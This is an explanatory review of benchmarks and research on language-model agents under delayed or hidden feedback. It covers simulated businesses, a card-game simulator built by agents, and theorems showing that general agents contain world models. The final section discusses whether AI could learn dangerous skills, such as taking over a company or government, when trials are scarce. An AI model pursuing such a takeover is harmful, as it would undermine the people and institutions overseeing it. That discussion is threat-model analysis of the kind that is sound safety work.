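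An agent can also identify a problem without correctly predicting how long it will last. Congestion that continues with probability 0.85 a week, for at most eight weeks, lasts almost five weeks on average. Claude Sonnet 5 skipped its order on the chance that conditions would ease within a week. It diagnosed the problem correctly but apparently misjudged its duration, so part of what the benchmark counts as a failure to act may be a flaw in the agent's world model.

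GPT-5.4 was already out of date when the developers ran it, as *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reviewed its successor, GPT-5.5, on 24 April. Newer models would probably score higher, but in the wholesale simulation GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote down the right remedy and failed to follow it.

### Clients whose contracts cannot be met

The hidden conditions in *STOCKTAKE* come and go, whereas *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a hidden fact that stays the same and costs them money every time they ignore it. The agent runs a simulated startup for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, choosing contracts from a market and assigning people to them. About a third of the clients are rigged. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount and the deadline becomes almost impossible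 to meet. Missing a deadline costs 35 per cent of the advertised payment and damages the company's reputation. The rigged contracts pay competitively, so the agent can't identify them by price.

The agent keeps only the last 20 turns of its conversation, although a run lasts hundreds. It can save anything else in a notebook that it sees on every turn.

Suppose 35 per cent of clients are rigged, and contracts fail 95 per cent of the time with rigged clients and 20 per cent of the time with honest ones. After one failure, the probability that a client is rigged rises from 35 to 72 per cent, and after a second it rises to 92 per cent. If the first contract succeeds instead, the probability falls to 3 per cent. Three or four contracts are usually enough to tell whether a client is rigged.

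An agent that does not sort its failures by client cannot do this calculation. It sees only that 46 per cent of its contracts fail, which looks like bad luck or tight deadlines. The natural response is to put more people on each contract, which raises salaries and does nothing about the clients. An agent that does not record its failures loses track of them once they drop out of its 20 turns. Its belief about the client then returns to 35 per cent, and it can repeat the same mistake all year.

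One command in the simulation lists each client's successes and failures, and the instructions tell the agent to check it. An agent can also detect a rigged client before anything has failed by comparing the work in a contract before and after accepting it. But the agent has to ask for this information, connect it with the client and act on it the next time that client makes an offer.

He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each. The table gives a selection.

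| Model | Average final funds | Notes written per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.00 million | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $409,000 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 0.0 |

In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never named a client to avoid in its notes, and half the models accepted rigged contracts more often than a random choice would have. The three leading models noticed when the work grew after they accepted a contract and wrote rules against the clients responsible. They accepted rigged contracts at a quarter of the rate of the next best model. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn and accepted 12 rigged contracts, all of which failed.

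He and colleagues call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, but they did not run any model without its notebook, and a more capable model may both take more notes and make better decisions. They also attribute 47 per cent of bankruptcies to rigged clients but do not give a count. The paper lists 14 bankruptcies among the 36 runs and the project's results page lists 10. Since 47 per cent of either is not a whole number, "about half" is the safest reading.

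Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest exception to the link between notes and success. In one run it wrote on turn 7 that it should take one contract at a time, then accepted four on turn 8. Grok 4.20, with six days of money left, accepted a contract from a client with no past successes. Even Claude Opus 4.6 once took a contract from a client it had listed as one to avoid.

These models are all at least eight months old. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in the results that He and colleagues published on 2 April 2026, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 by 24 April.

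Keeping more of the raw conversation in memory did not replace notes. When the developers increased the memory of four models to 30, 40 or 50 turns, three did best with 30, while GPT-5.4 did best with 20. Each model got worse when it kept more turns than its best number.

### Notes in place of probabilities

An agent's notes do the job of a belief in a POMDP, since they are what it carries forward from everything it has seen. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the notes as an approximation of the belief and points out a flaw in most agent memory systems, which store one conclusion for each observation and discard the alternatives. If an online service times out a few times, the agent may note that the service has failed, although it may only have been busy. The agent then avoids the service, so it never corrects the note, as in the hot stove effect.

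A list of clients to avoid carries the same risk. In the example above, an agent that bans a client after one failure is wrong 28 per cent of the time. If the agent instead records one failure in one contract, it can try the client again when a contract is small enough to risk.

Liao and colleagues' remedy is to store several possible conclusions, each with a confidence level. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion with confidence *p*, the new confidence is

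1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a limit of 0.99, and if the evidence supports a rival conclusion instead, the confidence drops to 0.25. With *p* and Δ both at 0.7, the result is 0.91. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, an agent with this memory succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the best rival system and 22 per cent for an agent with no memory. The numbers are not true probabilities, because the language model estimates the strength of each piece of evidence itself. The rule also treats each piece as independent, so three timeouts from one brief outage would count as three separate reasons to think the service had failed.

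Calculating the belief outside the language model avoids these errors if someone can supply T and O. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tests this on a standard puzzle with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates which door is safe 85 per cent of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points. After two sounds that agree, the chance of being right is 97 per cent and the average is +6.7, so a good player listens again after the first sound.

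The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When it relied on its own written notes, it never listened again and chose the safe door in 32 of 40 runs, the same as with no notes. When a separate program gave it the exact probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 runs. The sample is small, and in a larger task with 64 hidden states, exact probabilities gave no clear advantage.

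Inferring the hidden state correctly does not guarantee a good prediction. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a series of clues, and their updates occasionally matched the exact calculation, but their forecasts of what would happen next did not reliably improve.

Training may help with both. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a small program that keeps an approximate belief about the hidden state, updates it at every turn and always asks the question it expects to be most informative. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to imitate this program on made-up examples. On a puzzle about working out hidden circuits by testing them, the trained model got 97.4 per cent of the circuits right, compared with almost zero before training and 39.8 per cent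 for the best result previously reported for a language model.

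## Forecasting and simulating instead of retrying: a 500-day company and a card game

The reference policy in *STOCKTAKE* chose its orders by simulating about 200 possible futures, using probabilities its developers supplied. An agent without those probabilities can try to build its own simulation from what it has seen. In one 2026 project, agents forecast the finances of a software company while running it. In another that year, they wrote a simulator of a card game and trained a player in it.

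The company comes from *CEO-Bench*, which Haozhe Chen, Karthik Narasimhan and Zhuang Liu of Princeton University published in June and revised in July. The agent sells software subscriptions and decides on prices, advertising, product development, server capacity and customer support. It has 34 commands and a database of 19 tables, and it can write programs to use them. At the start of each simulated week, the test erases the agent's record of what it has done, except for a notes file it maintains.

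### Sixteen billing cycles

The simulated customers fall into 26 groups. Each customer has a hidden limit on price and a hidden minimum quality, which rises with the price. Customers reconsider their subscription only on their billing day, every 30 days, so a price change takes a month to have its full effect on cancellations. The 500 days contain 16 billing cycles, so an agent that tested one price at a time would get at most 16 tests, and each would risk the same company's money.

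Other changes would blur even those tests. Simplified slightly, the expected number of new customers in a group is

reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × social media × demand surge × (advertising + referrals)

Suppose advertising brings in 100 customers in a week when all the multipliers are 1. The agent doubles its advertising the next week, just as a seasonal dip multiplies demand by 0.8 and a weaker economy multiplies it by 0.75. It gains 200 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 120, customers. Doubling the budget seems to have brought in only 20 per cent more customers, although advertising worked as well as before. The agent sees the economic figures only later, as averages over a past period.

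The agent's decisions also affect each other. New customers put more load on the servers, overloaded servers lower the quality for everyone, and unhappy customers damage the reputation that brings in the next ones. When the company improves its product for everyone, competitors can copy between 20 and 50 per cent of the accumulated improvement, which raises what customers expect. They copy improvements aimed at one group more slowly. An agent therefore cannot find what works by changing one thing while holding the rest constant.

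### Results below a fixed rule

The developers ran 16 models three times each, always with the same random seed, and compared them with a fixed rule that never calls a language model. The table shows some of the results.

| Player | Best final cash | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
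| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above the starting $1 million, and none reached the fixed rule's total. Each score is the model's best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run came close to the top score, but its companies in the other two runs failed around day 190. Both leading models now have successors, which would probably do better.

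The comparison with the rule came out differently a month earlier. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives June results of $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the same $15.76 million for the rule. The simulation may have changed between the versions. The revised paper describes the penalty for small usage quotas as a subtraction from quality in the main text and as a much harsher multiplication in the appendix. A change like that could have ruined strategies that sold small quotas without affecting the fixed rule's result. Whatever the reason, the ranking of agents and rule is less settled than it appears in either version.

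The developers also shortened the run to 50 days, and no model finished above its starting cash. They conclude that models are weak even at short-term coordination. But 50 days may be too short to recover the early spending, since Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 of its best full run.

### The knowledge inside the rule

The fixed rule sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and concentrates on one customer group for the whole run. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $200 a day improving it for everyone. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. Each week it adjusts server capacity to recent use. It stops the optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. This apparently never happened, since a limit of $300,000 gave the same result.

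This rule contains a good deal of knowledge about the simulated world. It spends about 97 per cent of its development money on the kind of improvement that competitors copy slowly. It advertises through the most effective channel for the chosen group, which the developers' program looks up in a table inside the simulator. The agents can't see that table and have to estimate each channel's effect from their own sales.

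The developers also did their trial and error in advance. They ran 24 versions of the rule for the full 500 days, on the seed that the agents faced, and kept the best. That gave them 12,000 days of experience with the same company, while an agent has to earn its money on its first attempt. Because they chose the rule for its high score on that seed, it would probably earn less on a new one.

So the rule doesn't need to learn, because its designers had already done the learning. The same was true of the fixed buying rule in the wholesale simulation, which came with a correction for empty shelves. The win still shows that a simple strategy could make 15 times the starting cash without reacting to the changing market. The strategy did require steady spending before the income arrived, at a rate that would use up the $1 million in under five months without any income. Claude Opus 4.7 instead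 repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and even its best run lost 93 per cent of the money.

A fairer comparison would hide the channel table from the rule and choose the rule's settings on other seeds. It could also let each agent run 24 practice companies.

### Forecasts written as programs

Because the agents could not practise, the strongest ones wrote programs to predict what would happen. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the customers due for renewal that week by plan and join date.

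| Customers | Due for renewal | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Early joiners, plan A | 3,301 | 71.3% |
| Early joiners, plan B | 680 | 2.9% |
| Later joiners, plan A | 10,613 | 100% |
| Later joiners, plan B | 1,405 | 48.1% |

It then applied these rates to the customers due the following week and forecast $142,127 in renewals, or $90,360 in a worse case. Overall, 85 per cent of the customers in the table cancelled, but a forecast based on that single figure would go wrong whenever the mix of customers changed. The program assumes that each type of customer will behave next week as it did this week. This is a small world model that new billing data can correct every week.

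On day 469, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its cash in the final weeks, using the previous week's measurements. The program compared renewal rates from 90 to 40 per cent and included a fallback plan with a cheaper product and less support in case cancellations surged. The central forecast was a final balance of $12.603 million, and the company finished with $12.630 million. The error was 0.2 per cent because nearly all of that money was already in the bank. The forecast gain over the last month was about $16,000, and the actual gain was about $43,000.

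The developers say that performance correlates with such abilities. To measure forecasting, they had every agent predict its cash four weeks ahead. In the first weeks, the two strongest Claude models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. The two Claude models were also better at finding hidden structure. Random choice would put 20 per cent of the advertising for a given customer group into the best channel. The Claude models put in more than that, and the other three put in less. The Claude models also used the word "if" more often in their notes, which the developers treat as a sign of planning for different outcomes.

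Five models chosen from the two ends of a ranking are weak evidence for a correlation, because stronger models are better at most things and nearly any ability would separate the two groups. Failure also raises the measured error, since the same mistake in dollars is a larger percentage of a shrinking balance. GPT-5.5 scored above average on all the measures used in June, according to The Decoder, but its best run in the July results ended with $33,000. A better test would give a model a way to forecast and check whether its decisions improve, and the card-game project includes such a test.

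### A simulator for a card game

In *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026), a team of language-model agents produced a program that plays Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online game for eight people. Each turn, a player spends gold on fighters from a random selection, arranges up to seven of them and watches them fight another player's team automatically. The loser of each fight takes damage, and the game continues until one player is left. Players see an opponent's team only as it was when they last fought. A game takes about 15 turns and 450 actions per player, and only the finishing place, from first to eighth, counts.

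The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote a simulator with all 978 cards and other objects in the current version of the game, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate neural network, not a language model, to play in it. The network also played on the ladder, the game's public ranking, where it chose every action and a person pressed the corresponding key. The project played 392 ladder games in two weeks, and one processor core could simulate that many in about two seconds.

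Speed matters because the finishing place is a noisy result. Version 9 of the network came first in 12.8 per cent of simulated games, and version 10 in 24.2 per cent. Showing a difference of that size at two standard errors on the ladder would take about 90 games per version, or more than six days in all at the project's pace. The simulator ran 24,576 games per version, which reduced the random error to about 0.3 percentage points.

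The agents repeatedly read the latest results, looked for the largest weakness, changed the simulator or the training, trained a new network, tested it and sent it to the ladder if it was better. They communicated only through shared records, where they corrected an entry by adding a new one that referred to it. Over 20 days they ran about 10,000 experiments and delivered 23 versions. People wrote 418 messages, mostly to ask for progress reports, set goals or settle unclear rules.

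Five checks, which Ma and Wang call gates, controlled what entered the shared work.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Build | A change to the code passes all the tests |
| Contract | A network plays only with the version of the simulator it trained on |
| Comparison | Agents compare networks on one version of the simulator, over several random seeds |
| Delivery | A new network is better on seeds that played no part in choosing it |
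| Reality | Delivered networks play on the ladder, and agents replay those games in the simulator |

The first four gates only compare one piece of simulation with another. They can catch broken code and lucky scores, but a network that exploits a wrong rule in the simulator would pass all four. Only the last gate brings in new information about the real game.

The 392 live games provide more information than their finishing places alone, because an agent that replays a game can check each purchase and fight against the simulator. Together the games contain nearly 6,000 turns and some 176,000 actions to compare. A few real trials can therefore do a lot to correct a model even when they are too few to rank two players. Of the 184 fixes that came from the live games, 73 concerned differences in how the simulator and the live program described the same situation to the network, 51 concerned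 the program that operated the game, 46 concerned the rules and card data, and 14 adjusted the simulated opponents.

### Errors in the simulator

The most dramatic mistake involved a search that the agents added to the player. Before each decision, the search copied the current game, tried each option in the copies and chose the one that did best. This seemed to raise the first-place rate by 23.6 points. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, which determines all later chance events, so the search could see the cards and battle results that would actually come next. When the agents gave each copy fresh random numbers, the search changed the first-place rate by −0.65 ± 1.14 points.

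In the wholesale simulation, the developers could soundly replay identical random events because they were judging orders that the models had already placed. Replaying them to make a decision is misleading, because no real player can know those events in advance.

Another mistake was harder to see because, at one stage, the network's simulated results matched its live results on the ladder. The simulated opponents were too strong late in the game, but the simulator also made the network's own team grow too fast, and the two errors happened to cancel. Once the agents had fixed both, the simulated first-place rate rose to between 43 and 49 per cent. The best group of logged live games had a rate of 33 per cent, so the corrected simulator may have matched the ladder less well than the faulty one. A match on one overall figure is weak evidence that a model is right, and the fight-by-fight replays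 are a much stricter test.

Version 10's simulated first-place rate was nearly double that of version 9, but its ladder rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. In 18 of those games, the program that operated the live game failed in some way, for example by leaving a turn unfinished. The agents attributed the drop to these failures and to a weakness in the early and middle game that the simulated test had hidden. They stopped playing live, retrained the network and released version 11, which raised the rating to 10,910.

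In a later case, replays showed that the network sold its entire team in one turn far more often on the ladder than in the simulator. After one kind of choice, the live program and the simulator gave the network different values for the same input. The agents fixed this and added a check to the contract gate that the inputs from the two programs match exactly.

### Standing on the ladder

The rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007 by the 392nd game and later reached about 15,000, among the top 100 on the server. This is strong evidence that skill learned in the simulator carried over to games against people.

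The claim that the network rivals the very best players is less well supported. Ma and Wang compare its last 20 entries on a public leaderboard site with entries by the server's ten highest-rated players. The network came first in 80 per cent of its entries and the ten players in 59 per cent of theirs. But the site estimates each finishing place from a change in rating, and one entry can cover several games, so two decent results in a row might look like a single win. The last five versions had come first in only 33 per cent of 46 logged games. A player rated 15,000 may also meet easier opponents than the top ten do.

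### Language models with the simulator as a tool

The forecasting test includes 144 short-term choices from the game, such as how to arrange a team. GPT-6 Astra chose well 62 per cent of the time from a written description alone. When it could use a simulator up to 12 times per question, with each use playing the next fight 256 times, it reached 97 per cent. GLM-5.3 rose from 38 to 81 per cent. Intern-S2-Preview, a weaker model, rose only from 32 to 41 per cent, partly because models sometimes tried illegal moves or left good options untested.

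GPT-6 Astra had also answered 95 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, so its difficulty was working out their consequences. The gains are somewhat overstated, though, because the simulator also produced the answers used for scoring. A model that used it carefully would score well even where the simulator was wrong about the real game.

The tool also looks only one fight ahead. On separate questions about whole-turn plans, judged by the final result of the game, the trained network chose the best plan 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the best language model, which didn't have the tool. The network had already played millions of simulated games to the end.

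Training it was not cheap. The delivered versions took about 1,900 hours of graphics-processor time and the agents' other training runs about 16,700.

A card game also suits this approach unusually well, because the agents could generate the card data from the game's files and test each rule exactly. The files don't describe how people play, so the agents first built the simulated opponents from statistics on top human players, then adjusted them to match the opponents met on the ladder. With the same starting network and training time, this raised the first-place rate from 20.9 to 27.2 per cent, which Ma and Wang call their largest single gain. They measured it against simulated opponents adjusted in a similar way, so the gain on the ladder could be smaller. A simulator of a wholesale business would mostly have to get customers' reactions right, and there are no files to copy those from.

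## Whether success over long horizons requires a model of the world

The agents in the card-game project built a simulator because live games came too slowly to learn from. Researchers have long disputed whether a capable agent needs any such model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* that the world is its own best model. A robot that can see a chair does not need a stored map of the furniture, and the map will be wrong as soon as someone moves the chair. Brooks built robots from simple links between sensors and motors, such as a reflex that steered away from obstacles. According to *General agents contain world models*, he proposed that all intelligent behaviour could emerge in agents that only perceive and act, without learning any explicit representation of the world. On this view, an agent with good enough feedback does not need to predict.

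In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small working model of reality in their minds and try out actions on it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents this as an alternative to relying only on slow physical trial and error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Edward Tolman, who showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Repeating what worked before could not produce these shortcuts, because no earlier trial contained them.

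Brooks's side gained support from model-free agents, which learn to choose actions directly, without a separate part that predicts results. Some now handle a wide range of tasks. But researchers have found signs that such agents learn an implicit model anyway, which raises the question of whether a capable agent could avoid having one.

### What the theorem asks of an agent

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), later retitled *General agents contain world models*, answers this question with a proof. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see the full state and can get from any state to any other. Each action taken in a given state has a fixed transition probability P of leading to each possible next state. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities.

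A goal is a list of sub-goals to complete in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 60 per cent, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

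The theorem is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can work out an estimate of each transition probability with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### How a choice between two goals reveals the odds

Suppose a warehouse robot drops a crate 30 per cent of the time when it uses a certain grip. Someone who does not know this figure offers the robot a choice of two tasks. Both require it to pick up a crate 20 times with that grip, so only chance determines the number of drops. If the robot presses a green button, it succeeds by dropping the crate at most *k* times, and if it presses a red button, by dropping it more than *k* times.

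| *k* | Chance of success after green (at most *k* drops) | Chance of success after red (more than *k* drops) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 6 | 61% | 39% |
| 7 | 77% | 23% |

A robot that always picks the likelier task presses red up to *k* = 5 and green from *k* = 6. The questioner can then calculate the drop rate by dividing 6 by 20, which gives 0.30, without having seen the robot lift a crate.

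An imperfect robot can give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.1, the robot must still switch at 6, because at *k* = 5 the green task has only 71 per cent of the red task's chance of success. If δ is 0.5, the robot may press either button at 5 and 6, so it could switch at 5, 6 or 7, and the estimate could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35. More attempts narrow this range, because the share of drops in a longer run stays closer to the true rate. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (use the grip, get the required result) and the button adds one, so a task with 20 attempts has a depth of 41.

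The robot has to press a button before its first attempt, so it cannot find the answer by trying and has only the knowledge of the grip it started with.

For an event with even odds (P = 0.5), the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth *n* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The limits in the first row are uninformative, since a guess of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the true probability. At a depth of 501, even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate is enough to estimate the probability to within 0.10.

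The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 per cent and δ is 0.1, the error limit at a depth of 51 is 2.1 percentage points, so the agent may act as if the event were impossible. Estimating the probability to within half a percentage point requires a depth of 881. An agent can therefore be good at fairly long tasks and still have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a hundred tries.

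Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment is good evidence that the questions can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether model-free agents acquire one.

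### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. These agents need to know which action is best, but not by how much. A robot that has to lift one crate safely will choose the same grip whether its two options fail 30 and 40 per cent of the time or 1 and 2 per cent. In the proof, Richens and colleagues consider a world in which every action has the same odds. Any choice is then optimal, whatever those odds are, so an observer cannot infer the odds from the agent's choices.

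In the simulated wholesale business, an agent maximizing only one day's profit could likewise choose correctly without knowing that neglected customers leave. It would need that knowledge only if it had to maximize profit over the whole quarter.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both conditions. For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the green and red buttons always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, but the drop rate can't be inferred from its choices. The error limit is also larger, at 0.19 instead of 0.11 when P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 51.

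Cifuentes also found that simpler questions are enough. The agent can choose between, say, three drops in a row and eight safe lifts in a row. If the chance of a drop is *p*, these tasks succeed with probabilities *p*³ and (1 − *p*)⁸. The choice shows which probability is larger, and varying the numbers of drops and lifts narrows down *p*. The error in the estimate is almost inversely proportional to the depth.

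The extension to hidden states is surprising, because it applies even to an agent that always observes the same thing and so can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the proof's goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action without noticing. The agent needs knowledge only for its first decision, between the two buttons. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking a long time. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the true probabilities.

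The second case is closer to real tasks, where an agent is usually judged on visible results. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) analysed this case using bets on future observations. To bet well in a world with hidden states, an agent must remember whatever would change its bets. Good bets do not generally reveal the true probabilities, though, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations.

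Suppose that an honest client and a rigged one make identical offers, and that contracts succeed 80 per cent of the time with the honest client and 5 per cent of the time with the rigged one. An agent that has forgotten both clients' records has to bet the same way on each. If it sees the two equally often, its best strategy is always to bet on failure, which is right 57.5 per cent of the time. An agent that remembers the records can be right 87.5 per cent of the time. This is a mathematical version of what happened to agents in the simulated startup that kept no notes on their clients.

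Nayebi also replaced the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal with one that it perform well on average, which is easier for real agents to meet. The conclusion depends on which tasks the average includes, because an agent need not learn distinctions that no task tests.

### Many goals, not one long one

These results concern the breadth of an agent's abilities and don't prove that long tasks require a world model. An agent with one goal needs to know much less. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about…*, quantifies this for an agent that maximises a single reward, even one summed over unlimited time. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about the environment can learn from the agent's optimal policy only which action is best in each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 46 bits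 (46 yes-or-no answers), while a full model of the same world consists of 2,000 probabilities.

The fixed rule in *CEO-Bench*, which beat the language models in the July results without predicting anything, had to handle only one company and one goal. It would have been useless for other goals, such as losing exactly a tenth of the company's customers or doubling its sales in one region. The theorem is about the ability to meet goals like these on the first attempt.

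The theorem concerns only what an agent can do after learning, so it applies whether the feedback was immediate or late, clean or noisy. The agent's model may itself have come from trial and error, as it did in the experiment, where the agents learned from random steps. An agent may therefore have a good model because it was allowed to fail many times during training. The theorem doesn't solve the practical problem of delayed feedback. If every trial takes three months, an agent that has to learn the odds from trials will learn them slowly, whether or not it stores them as a model.

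The condition on the agent is also very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state must violate it for some goal if goals can be deep enough. Small errors multiply, so an agent that loses 1 per cent of its chance of success at each sub-goal has 90 per cent of the best possible chance after ten sub-goals, but only 37 per cent after a hundred. As goals get deeper, the theorem's limits tighten, but the condition also becomes harder for real agents to meet.

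Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They used the check on an agent that navigates a simulated maze. When they placed a key and a door where the agent's knowledge had passed, it reliably found the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper where its knowledge had failed, it often got stuck going in circles. The check requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, so it works best in a simulator or in a setting with plenty of records. It is little use for a new business whose odds nobody has measured.

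### Having a model and using it

The theorem establishes that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to make predictions. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, a table of about 50,000 entries could store the right button for every question of depth 51. Anyone could recover the probabilities from it, but the agent using it would only be looking up answers.

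*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a table would not be enough for a realistic agent in a complex environment, because the agent could only guess crudely when it met something new. It would have to keep modelling as it went along. This is plausible, since the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no table could cover them, but the argument concerns practical limits and goes beyond the theorem.

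Experiments show that agents can neglect a world model that is available to them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment, where they could test actions before taking them. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and can get one permanently stuck. The agents ran on nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Some used the copy in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when it was available. Larger GPT models used it less often than smaller ones. Qian and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the agents' poor judgement about when to simulate, how to interpret the result and how to act on it.

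Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra has since used the card-game simulator very effectively. But newer models still sometimes fail to act on information they have. In the wholesale simulation, for example, GPT-6 Astra failed to act on its own notes.

A possible reason, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), is that a language-model agent's knowledge of its environment is scattered across the model's parameters, its instructions, stored notes, tools and the program that runs it, which makes that knowledge hard to inspect or update. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have world models at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Yann LeCun's view that models which generate text one piece at a time lack them in principle.

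### Worlds with no way back

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes the mistakes that matter most, which are those that cannot be undone. The warehouse robot can drop 20 crates because there is always another crate. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database cannot return to the state before the deletion, and a wholesaler cannot win back a customer who has left for good. The proof estimates a probability using many attempts at the same action, so it does not work for an action that can happen only once. With a single attempt, the depth is 3, and the limit on the error for an event with even odds is 0.53, which any estimate between 0 and 1 would satisfy.

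An agent also has most reason to predict when an action is irreversible, since it cannot try the action and see what happens. The case for a model there rests on this common-sense argument, which *Agentic Large Language Models* also makes, and not on the theorem. *General agents contain world models* does point out that an agent that must succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, is in much the same position as the robot that has to press a button before its first lift. This applies to an agent that has to handle many such tasks, since an agent that faces a single irreversible choice could have a rule against it.

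The assumption that the odds never change is also unrealistic. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that physical systems keep changing and that the most important events, such as rare safety-critical failures, may be missing from the training data. A model learned from past data can therefore be accurate about everything that has happened and still be wrong about an event that would cause a disaster. Online learning would help, but only as fast as the environment produces new results.

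### Judging dangerous capability when feedback is poor

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to handle new tasks is limited by its ability to learn how the world works. Where nobody can build a good model in advance, the agent must learn by acting, and it can learn only as fast as the environment responds. This is relevant to a debate about how quickly AI could become dangerous.

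In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change high-stakes work slowly, partly because developers have to learn from real use and cannot safely rush it, as with self-driving cars. A similar argument applies to dangerous abilities. Programs mastered chess and Go by playing millions of games against themselves, each with a clear result. Nobody can run a million trial takeovers of a company or a government. Results would arrive late and depend partly on luck, and a failed attempt would alert its targets. If agents can learn such skills only from real attempts, their abilities will grow slowly, and people will have time to notice.

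The weak point in this argument is the word "only", because a language model starts with knowledge that people gained by trial and error and wrote down. Zhu notes that training text contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach a model what follows from an action. Written knowledge can help a great deal. The wholesale buyer, for example, gained more from better instructions than from its own training.

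Written knowledge has gaps, though. People rarely record skills they use without thinking, and failures often go unpublished. If nobody has ever carried out a plan, there is no record of how it turns out, so the argument from poor feedback still largely applies.

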